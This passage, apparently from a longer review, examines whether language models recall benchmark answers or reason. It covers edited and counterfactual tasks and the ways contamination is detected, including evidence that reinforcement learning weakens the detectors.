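| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B, a specialized math model, lost 25 points on the training problems and gained almost 3 on the test problems. Added difficulty can hardly explain a difference of 28 points. For o1-mini, the difference is about 3 points, which is within the noise for groups of this size.

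On the hard edits, o1-mini lost 15 points on the training problems and 17 on the test problems. Its drop therefore doesn't seem to depend on having trained on these particular problems. It could come from the added difficulty or from general methods it learned elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the test problems are also public, so o1-mini may have seen them too.

Answers are easy to change in code problems, because running the program gives the new one. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took automated tests from real Python projects, hid the expected output and asked models to predict it from the code. This requires tracing the calculation through several files. Even when given exactly the files it needed, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted only 69.1% of outputs correctly. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the inputs and outputs while keeping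 the program's logic the same. All seven models did worse on the rewritten tests, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models partly rely on memorization. But a new input can also make a test harder, by involving more awkward values or a longer path through the program. Predicting the *old* output for the new input would be a more specific sign of recall.

Difficulty also complicates tests that keep the original answer. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes the story and facts of a problem but keeps its numbers, calculation and answer. For example, a problem about a spreading plague could become one about a spreading rumor. All 14 models scored lower on the GSM8K variants than on the originals, by 2.6 to 6.8 points. As with a paraphrase, a model that repeats the old answer is still marked correct, so accuracy on these variants can't by itself reveal answer recall.

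The way Singh and colleagues selected their variants could also lower scores. They gave each variant to three other models and, if all three were right or all three were wrong, kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. Suppose 950 of 1,000 variants are easy, the other 50 divide the models, and the filter removes half of the easy ones. A model that solves every easy variant and half of the others would score 97.5% before filtering and 95.2% afterwards, even if the new stories made no problem harder. At the strictest setting, which removes every variant on which the three models agree, the average relative drop reached about 28% when the new stories were combined with other edits. Human reviewers checked that the variants made sense, but a variant that makes sense can still be harder than the original.

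### When the old answer comes back

Counting how often a model returns the old answer largely avoids this problem. A harder question makes errors more likely, but it usually doesn't favor the old answer over other wrong answers. On the simple edits in *MATH-Perturb*, the three strongest models each returned the old answer at most twice in 279 problems.

The models gave the old answer 5 to 10 times on the hard edits, where procedure recall can also lead to that answer, as in the seating problem. The researchers compared the wording of these responses with the models' responses to the original problems. Across all 18 models, they found only one case of a model repeating its original response. In the other cases, the models wrote new solutions that ended in the old answer, often because they ignored or misunderstood the changed condition.

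A model can memorize many solutions and still rarely return the old answer. For example, MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems in their original form but only 12 after the simple edits, a net loss of 41. It returned the old answer only 13 times across the training and test problems. If it had memorized the solutions to those 41 problems, at most about a third of them led back to the old answer, slightly below the 40% assumed in the earlier calculation. In the remaining cases, the model failed in some other way, perhaps by mixing the new numbers into a partly memorized solution.

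Liu and colleagues ran their number-edit test in 11 languages, with results similar to those already given for English. Without written reasoning, their largest model matched the old answer on 27% to 47% of the edited questions, depending on the language, with an average of 33%. With written reasoning, it did so on 16% to 26%, with an average of about 20%. Edits that accidentally left the correct answer unchanged inflate both figures, so they can't explain the gap. Guessing might explain part of it, because a model that can't write out its steps may spread its ten attempts over more numbers and so have more chances to hit the old answer.

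The differences between languages are also hard to explain by memorization alone. The smallest model matched the old answer on 52% of the edited questions in Swahili and 31% in English, although its training data almost certainly contained far more math problems in English. It may have recognized the problem in Swahili but missed the changed number. The selection of questions could also matter, because the test used only those that a model could answer without written reasoning. In a language the model handles poorly, these may be mostly questions with small answers that are easy to guess.

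In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can change the correct option without editing the question. Suppose the options for the baker problem are 22, 32, 72 and 112. The evaluator replaces 22 with "None of the other answers", which is now correct. A model that picks the option it associates most strongly with the question may now choose 72 because that number appears in the usual solution. A model that calculates 22 will choose the new option because 22 is no longer listed.

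But a model that recalls 22 can do the same. The test therefore detects reliance on recognizing a familiar option but can miss recall of the answer itself. The substitution also makes the question harder, since the model must now reject three numbers instead of finding one that fits. Some models may avoid "none" options because those options were rarely correct in the training data. Making the same substitution in newly written questions would show how much it lowers accuracy when a model has no stored answer to recall.

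## What do tasks with altered rules reveal?

An evaluator can also keep the numbers in a question and change a rule that readers normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. A familiar task with altered rules is called a counterfactual task. Because training text contains far fewer examples of the altered version, a model that relies on stored answers or methods should do much worse on it, while one that computes from the stated rules should do about as well as before.

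### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w:

y = f_w(x)

For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the base. Changing how many rolls the baker sells changes x. Wu and colleagues keep x fixed and change w from the default conditions of most training text to less common ones.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since the sum becomes 25 + 56 = 81, or 9 × 9. A model that ignores the new rule will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9. A sum like 12 + 34 wouldn't work as a test because the answer is 46 in both bases.

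A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they ask which number comes next; for example, the number after 18 is 20, not 19. If a model passes the check but fails the addition, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, although the model may still lose track of the rule during a longer calculation.

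The 11 tasks include fingering chords on a retuned guitar, drawing objects upside down, and deducing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. The table shows results on three of them for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

| Task and altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
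| Predict a Python program's output, with list items numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

GPT-4's score of 53.6% on 400 chess openings is indistinguishable from guessing, which would score 50% because half the openings were legal. GPT-4 could identify where the swapped pieces stood but apparently couldn't use that information. But it solved more than a third of the base-9 sums, far more than it could have by reciting base-10 answers. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

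### Is the altered task just harder?

People would also do worse in base 9. An accountant used to base 10 would be slower and make more mistakes, but that wouldn't mean the accountant had been reciting sums from memory all along. The altered task can also take more steps, such as converting both numbers to base 10 before adding them and then converting the result back. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the two versions, and the same is true of edited math problems. They hypothesize that people would cope with the new rules if they had enough time.

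Some of their results help separate the effects of difficulty and practice. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 but only 23.4% in base 9. The two bases are about equally hard, but base 8 is common in computing, so the difference probably comes from training. GPT-4 might have stored many base-8 sums, or it might have learned a more reliable procedure for base 8, as a person would with practice.

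With 16 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8, the same as in base 10. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to 1,000 test questions, so GPT-4 must have been able to carry out the procedure, even if it rarely did so without examples. Wu and colleagues emphasize that accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 remained below that in base 10 and that further examples were helping less and less.

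They also see a sign of memorization in longer sums. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. But a model that reasons with a fixed chance of error in each column would also lose proportionally more accuracy in base 9. If it gets two columns right 38.6% of the time, it should get four right 0.386² = 14.9% of the time, close to the observed 14.6%. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation predicts 96% for four digits in base 10, where GPT-4 scored 83.4%.

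### The letter-string dispute

Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how much of a performance gap between original and altered tasks is due to the altered tasks being harder. In a dispute over letter puzzles, both sides tested people as well as models.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on a set of analogy puzzles. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. Critics attributed such results to what Webb et al. (2025) call "approximate retrieval" of similar training material.

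Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested whether GPT models fall back on the ordinary alphabet when a puzzle uses a scrambled one. If e and m trade places, for example, m follows d and e follows l. When the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it, a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l should become i j k e. A model that still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. The GPT models did worse with scrambled alphabets than with the ordinary one.

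In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new puzzles also test counting. To find how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must work out their positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run programs, which it used only to look up those positions. GPT-4 then did about as well as people, and significantly better than it did without the tool. The mistakes it made with the tool also resembled human ones, since 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell recorded.

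This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. Without the tool, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while with the tool it usually wrote out a chain of thought. Either the program or the written reasoning could explain the difference in performance. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because GPT-4 attempted only 120 puzzles with the tool.

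*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) followed with a larger study of 263 people. It added a comprehension check, which asked which letter came before or after another, and alphabets made of symbols. The models usually passed the check, so trouble finding a neighboring letter probably doesn't explain most of their failures. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. On more complicated puzzles, people did poorly too, and the contrast was smaller.

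The same study also included puzzles made of digit grids, which don't require counting through an alphabet. Each grid had one missing entry, always at the bottom right in the original version. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank or replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original grid | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
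| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. Its accuracy barely changed when the symbols did, so it was unlikely to be recalling familiar digit sequences. The results fit recall of a procedure better, because a model that has learned to continue a pattern will do well when the missing entry comes last and badly when it has to work backward from later entries.

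The human results weaken the objection that altered tasks are harder for everyone, at least for the simple letter puzzles and the grids. But Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used short prompts and tested no reasoning models, so their findings mostly concern how GPT models performed without room to work through a problem. Webb and colleagues showed what GPT-4 could do when it had that room.

### Hidden facts

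Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object to the name "counterfactual". In the formal theory of causation that they follow, a counterfactual question takes three steps:

1. infer some hidden fact from what actually happened;
2. change one condition;
3. predict the result, keeping the hidden fact the same.

Adding in base 9 needs only the last two steps, which makes it an intervention. The baker problem can be changed into a true counterfactual. Suppose the baker makes 72 rolls, throws away a few burnt ones, sells 50 and has 19 left. How many would have been left if the baker had sold 40? The solver must first infer that 72 − 50 − 19 = 3 rolls were burnt, then calculate 72 − 40 − 3 = 29. If the question gives the number of burnt rolls, the problem is an intervention again.

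Vashishtha and colleagues wrote two versions of many programming and math problems, one of which gave a value that the other hid. On the math problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when given the value and 68.6% when it was hidden. On the programming problems, reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when given the value. When o4-mini had to infer the value, it found the complete set of possible answers for 42% to 90% of the questions, depending on the type of program.

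The distinction matters for measuring causal reasoning, but much less for telling reasoning from recall, because an intervention already changes the correct answer. A lower score on the hidden-fact questions isn't evidence of memorization, because they require an extra step and some have several valid answers that the model must list.

Their training experiment bears more directly on procedure recall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs with simple if-else branches, either by having it imitate a stronger model's written solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Imitation raised its score on similar programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but its score on programs with loops fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%. It also improved accuracy on math word problems, whereas imitation did not. The model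 trained by imitation had apparently learned a method that worked for one kind of program. Even the model trained with reinforcement learning failed on most programs with loops.

### Familiar and fictitious documents

An evaluator can also alter facts rather than rules. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing its names, dates and numbers. They constrained the replacements so that the facts stayed consistent, with events in order and parts adding up to their totals. A model that worked only from the document should do equally well on the real and fictitious versions.

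On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious documents. On those whose answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant drop. Unfamiliar names alone would make both kinds of question harder, so the difference suggests that knowing the real answer had helped.

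When the models got a changed question wrong, however, they rarely gave the real-world answer. It accounted for 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the models weren't usually recalling memorized answers instead of using the document.

Recall could still have raised the scores on the real documents. Suppose a model can work out 92 of 100 answers from any document and has memorized the real answers to four of the other eight. It will score 96% on the real documents and 92% on the fictitious ones. If it detects that the facts have changed, it may never give an old answer on the fictitious documents, even though recall explains the whole gap. These illustrative figures are close to the overall scores of 95.7% and 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study.

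Part of the gap may come from reading or copying unfamiliar names and numbers rather than from reasoning. All nine models also did worse on questions that only required them to find a changed fact in the text, with drops of 1.9 to 9.3 points, six of them significant. More reasoning did not remove the overall gap for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

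### Newer models and small gaps

In *Absurd World*, Albright and colleagues keep the altered task much closer in difficulty to the original. Besides their entropy results, they report the accuracy of 14 models on soccer shootouts in which two teams take five shots each. They break the game into symbols, actions and rules, then change one or more of them. Misses may earn points, the lowest score may win, or the players may shoot a net at a ball, but every version requires the same simple counting.

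The version in which misses score is a particularly good test because the winner changes in every game that isn't a tie. Both teams take five shots, so the team with more hits has fewer misses. If hits and misses are equally likely, about 25% of games are ties, and a model that kept the usual rule would be right only on those.

These are the average scores without solved examples in the prompt:

| Rule | Five cheap models | Seven expensive models | Two reasoning models |
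|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Misses score | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Misses score, ball and net swapped | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

The largest failure came from Gemma-2-27B, an older Google model, which was right 81% of the time under the usual rules and 48% of the time when misses counted as scores. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and a Llama model from Nvidia, made no mistakes under any of the seven sets of rules. Each set had 100 games, so either model's true error rate on a given set could still be as high as about 3%.

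A gap appeared when the prompt included three solved examples, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 98% under the usual rules and 88% when misses earned points. Albright and colleagues drew the altered-rule questions from the half that models had most often failed, so the altered games may have been harder than the ordinary ones.

Together with o4-mini's near-perfect scores on altered program inputs, these results show that reasoning models from 2025 could already follow simple altered rules with few or no errors. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance in 2023 therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. The strongest models today are considerably more capable than any in these studies.

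Suppose a current model scores 99% on addition in base 10 and 96% in base 9. Reciting base-10 answers couldn't produce the 96%, so the model must have a procedure that takes account of the base. The three-point gap shows only that this procedure is less reliable in base 9, perhaps because of less practice or an extra conversion. It doesn't show what share of its base-10 answers the model recited. An evaluator would learn more from the errors. If most of the wrong answers are what the sum would be in base 10, such as 89 for 27 + 62, the model is using base-10 addition in those cases. If they are scattered, ordinary calculation mistakes are more likely.

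The absence of a gap can also mislead. Wu and colleagues published their questions and the models' responses in 2023, and developers can easily generate millions of base-9 sums for training. A newer model may have trained on the altered task enough that it is now familiar. An evaluator would have to invent a new rule to test whether the model can follow one it hasn't trained on.

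## Can contamination be detected, and what does a detection prove?

Inventing new rules takes work, so evaluators more often reuse public questions and try to detect whether a model trained on them. A positive result can support three claims, which are easy to confuse.

### Exposure, reproduction and use

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model trained on a web page containing the baker problem and its solution. The suspicion could mean any of these:

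1. Exposure: the page was in the training data.
2. Reproduction: the model can produce the page's solution, word for word or nearly so.
3. Use: the model relied on the stored solution when it answered 22.

A model can't always reproduce text it saw in training, as Sela's crayon problem showed, and a model that can recite a solution may still work out the answer itself. A leaked solution inflates a score only if the model uses it, but the common detectors test whether the model has seen the solution or can reproduce it.

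| Method | What the evaluator checks | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Whether the training data and the question share a long run of words | Exposure |
| Perplexity | How high a probability the model gives the text | Exposure, and reproduction if the text is the leaked solution |
| Min-k% Prob | How high a probability the model gives the text's least likely tokens | Exposure |
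| Reference-model comparison | Whether the model gives the text a higher probability than a similar model does | Exposure |
| CDD | Whether repeated samples have nearly the same wording | Reproduction |
| Completion test | Whether the model can finish a truncated question | Reproduction |
| CoDeC | Whether another text from the same dataset raises or lowers the probability | Exposure to the dataset or to similar text |

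### How the standard detectors work

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI checked for contamination by searching for shared 13-grams with GPT-3 and matching 50-character strings with GPT-4. A long match nearly proves that the model was exposed to the text, but the lack of a match proves little because the search misses passages that say the same thing in different words. The search also requires the training data, which most developers keep secret.

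Outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior whether it trained on a text, a task known as membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. Detectors for language models mostly use a simpler signal, the probability the model assigns to a text.

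Perplexity summarizes that probability. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

Suppose a ten-token text has eight predictable tokens, each with probability 0.9, plus an unusual surname and a number. A model not trained on the text might give the surname and the number a probability of 0.01 each, so the whole text has a perplexity of 2.7. A model trained on it might give them 0.3 each, for a perplexity of 1.4. Min-k% Prob keeps the predictable tokens from diluting this difference by averaging the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, typically the bottom 20%. Here those are the surname and the number, and the average is −4.6 for the first model and −1.2 for the second.

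Some texts are easy for any model to predict, even one that wasn't trained on them. Reference-model methods correct for this by using a second model that presumably wasn't trained on the test. Suppose one solution has an average loss of 0.3 per token in the suspect model and 0.35 in the reference model, while another has losses of 0.6 and 1.5. The first looks more suspicious by perplexity, because its loss in the suspect model is lower. A method called LiRA divides the suspect model's loss by the reference model's, which gives 0.86 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the second looks more suspicious. This works only if the two models are otherwise similar.

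### How strong is a positive result?

A detector can rank questions fairly well but still be unreliable on any single one. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions leaked, and the detector's scores for leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width. If its AUROC is 75%, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean questions will catch only 24% of the leaked ones, and 35% of the flagged questions will have leaked. With an AUROC of 89% and the same 5% rate of wrong flags, the detector will catch about 54% of the leaked questions, and about 54% of the flagged questions will have leaked.

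Nobody outside the company can set a threshold that is known to flag 5% of the clean questions. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, point out that this would require knowing how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the text. Outsiders can't retrain a large model to find out. Zhang and colleagues propose sounder forms of proof, including data extraction and canaries, which are special strings planted in the data. For example, a benchmark's publisher could pick one of 1,000 serial numbers at random and print it beside the questions. A model that had never seen the file would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that number a higher probability than the other 999. If a model did so, that would be good evidence of exposure to the published file, but it wouldn't show that the model used the file to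 answer anything.

Membership tests also tend to flag texts that merely resemble training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often misclassified unseen neighbors of a training example as training examples. They concluded that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples, but not reliably which of them the model trained on.

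A negative result is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that these signals may become much less informative for pretraining, where datasets are vast. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that querying a closed model can't verify the absence of overlap, so a report should often list the model's contamination as "unknown".

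### Testing a whole dataset at once

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) gives up on single questions and scores a whole dataset. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better after seeing an example of it. If the model trained on the dataset, another example adds little and may disrupt the memorized patterns. The evaluator therefore:

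1. measures the average log probability of each text on its own;
2. puts another text from the same dataset in front of it and measures again;
3. reports the percentage of texts whose log probability fell.

Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous. On models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets used in training from those that weren't with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain loss, 78.5% for Min-k% Prob and 89.6% for a method that adjusts for how compressible a text is.

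These figures describe datasets, so they can't be compared with an AUROC for individual questions. The seen datasets were portions of large corpora, such as scientific papers and code, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. A second experiment makes it less likely that CoDeC was only detecting this difference. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, the scores rose above 90% every time.

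Fine-tuning on MMLU questions also gave high contamination scores on MMLU questions that the model had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high contamination score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, since closely related or synthetic text can also produce one. They see this sensitivity to similar text as a strength, because training on such text also makes a benchmark score less trustworthy.

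CoDeC failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset. Heavy training for chat and reasoning had made this model poor at continuing ordinary text, and its confidence fell even when the preceding text was identical to the text it had to predict.

### Reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models whose contamination they controlled. They leaked half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, which have 1,244 questions in total. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each leaked question, with a solution written by a stronger model. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more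 likely.

Developers of reasoning models rarely publish the solutions they train on, so the researchers ran most of the detectors on the model's own answers. This is harder than the task in Sela's experiments, where the detectors were run on the leaked text itself. The perplexity detector's AUROC was only 52% when it was applied to the questions alone.

The table shows the average AUROC over the six benchmarks before reinforcement learning on clean questions and after 64, 110 and 156 steps of it.

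| Detector | Before | 64 steps | 110 steps | 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (ratio to a reference model) | 89.1% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| Ref (difference from a reference model) | 65.5% | 60.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Loss (equivalent to perplexity) | 75.5% | 61.3% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| Min-k% Prob | 75.0% | 61.3% | 56.1% | 50.9% |
| Max-k% (most likely tokens) | 69.8% | 52.3% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
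| CDD | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| Zlib (adjusts for compressibility) | 53.4% | 48.1% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Completion of a truncated question | 52.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Neighbor (compares with reworded questions) | 50.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| Min-k%++ (standardized Min-k%) | 49.6% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 42.7% |

Loss, Min-k% Prob and Max-k%, which need no reference model, averaged 73.4% before reinforcement learning and were close to chance by the end. LiRA fell at every stage but still worked to some extent at 156 steps. Half of the detectors were little better than chance throughout.

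The averages are noisy because each benchmark counts equally, and the two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each. With 15 leaked and 15 unseen problems, a detector no better than chance could easily have an AUROC anywhere from 30% to 70%. But the decline is also clear on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems. The loss detector's AUROC fell from 69% to 49% on that benchmark, and LiRA's fell from 85% to 66%.

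Most of the inflation in the scores remained. These are the average accuracies before and after the 64-step run:

| Fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Clean plus leaked questions | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of inflation remained after reinforcement learning, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before it. Comparing both models after reinforcement learning gives 5.0 points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the gap between the contaminated and clean models is 7.4 points before reinforcement learning and 6.3 after.

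### Why the gap between seen and unseen questions closes

Reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model more likely to write the sorts of solutions that earned rewards. These solutions rely on general habits, such as how to set up an equation or check a result, which also apply to questions outside the training data. Output entropy therefore falls on both seen and unseen questions. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", a dramatic drop in entropy early in training, as a common problem.

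Detectors rely on the model being more confident about leaked questions than unseen ones. Reinforcement learning can shrink this gap because the model's confidence about unseen questions has more room to rise. Suppose the average loss per token is 0.20 on leaked questions and 0.35 on unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. If the losses are normally distributed, the detector's AUROC is 86%. If reinforcement learning then lowers the averages to 0.12 and 0.14 and both standard deviations to 0.05, the AUROC falls to 61%.

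Four further passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination. Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and similar methods that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. By their analysis, correct solutions vary more for unseen questions than for seen ones, and clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual solutions. Typical solutions then have more influence on training, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones.

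Their experiments support this explanation. The loss detector's score fell from 75.5% to 61.3% after GRPO, but only to 73.3% when they removed clipping. After RAFT, a simpler method that fine-tunes on correct answers without clipping, the score was 77.5%. After a version of RAFT with clipping, it was 57.6%. The mathematical argument is less secure than these results because it assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions, while these runs used other questions.

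Looking inside the model may help detect contamination. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) combine measurements from a model's successive layers and report better detection than methods based on its output. But they studied questions that leaked during reinforcement learning itself, which is a different case. When Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, the classifier's AUROC fell from 66% to 51% after GRPO.

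### When contamination comes last

A developer could also add the leaked questions at the end of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models for seven passes on only the leaked half of the benchmarks, with written solutions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | LiRA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
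| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 60.2% |

The last two columns give the detectors' AUROC. Wang and colleagues call detection near random in this setting, which is fair for most of the ten methods but slightly understates LiRA's performance. On MMLU-Pro questions about subjects such as law and history, which need less written reasoning, the best detectors still reached about 76% for the largest model.

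Fine-tuning raised the models' confidence about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the leaked half. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models absorbed the knowledge and methods in the solutions instead of memorizing particular texts, which would explain why detectors that look for memorized text failed. But higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, so accuracy on the unseen questions has to be checked separately.

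### Semantic duplicates and shallow generalization

Spiesberger and colleagues first looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its data. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data for texts similar in meaning to the questions, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the benchmark question.

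They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The MBPP result is unsurprising, because MBPP includes tasks as common as flattening a nested list. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because they didn't search everything and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms could inflate the figure, because each problem had 100 candidates. If 1.4% of the wrong candidates were independently accepted as duplicates, 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The judge's false-alarm rate was as high as 5.5% in a comparison with human labels, although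 a stronger model then rechecked the pairs it flagged.

The researchers next fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They used MBPP, the story-based reasoning problems in MuSR, and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
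| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

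On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points on problems the model had never seen, as much as on problems it had seen. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean gains on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

Other benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and exact duplicates of about half of that benchmark were already in Olmo 3's training data. The gain on MBPP carried over to a related benchmark, HumanEval. The evidence that MuSR gains don't carry over is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark both before and after training, so a modest improvement in skill may not have shown up in its scores.

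A further experiment tested a level of contamination meant to be realistic. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts. The researchers added duplicates of MuSR problems at that rate to the fine-tuning data of three models. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

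This dose may be high for a benchmark like MuSR, because the rate comes from common programming exercises and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment also duplicated 125 problems at once, so one in every 20 training examples was a MuSR-style problem.

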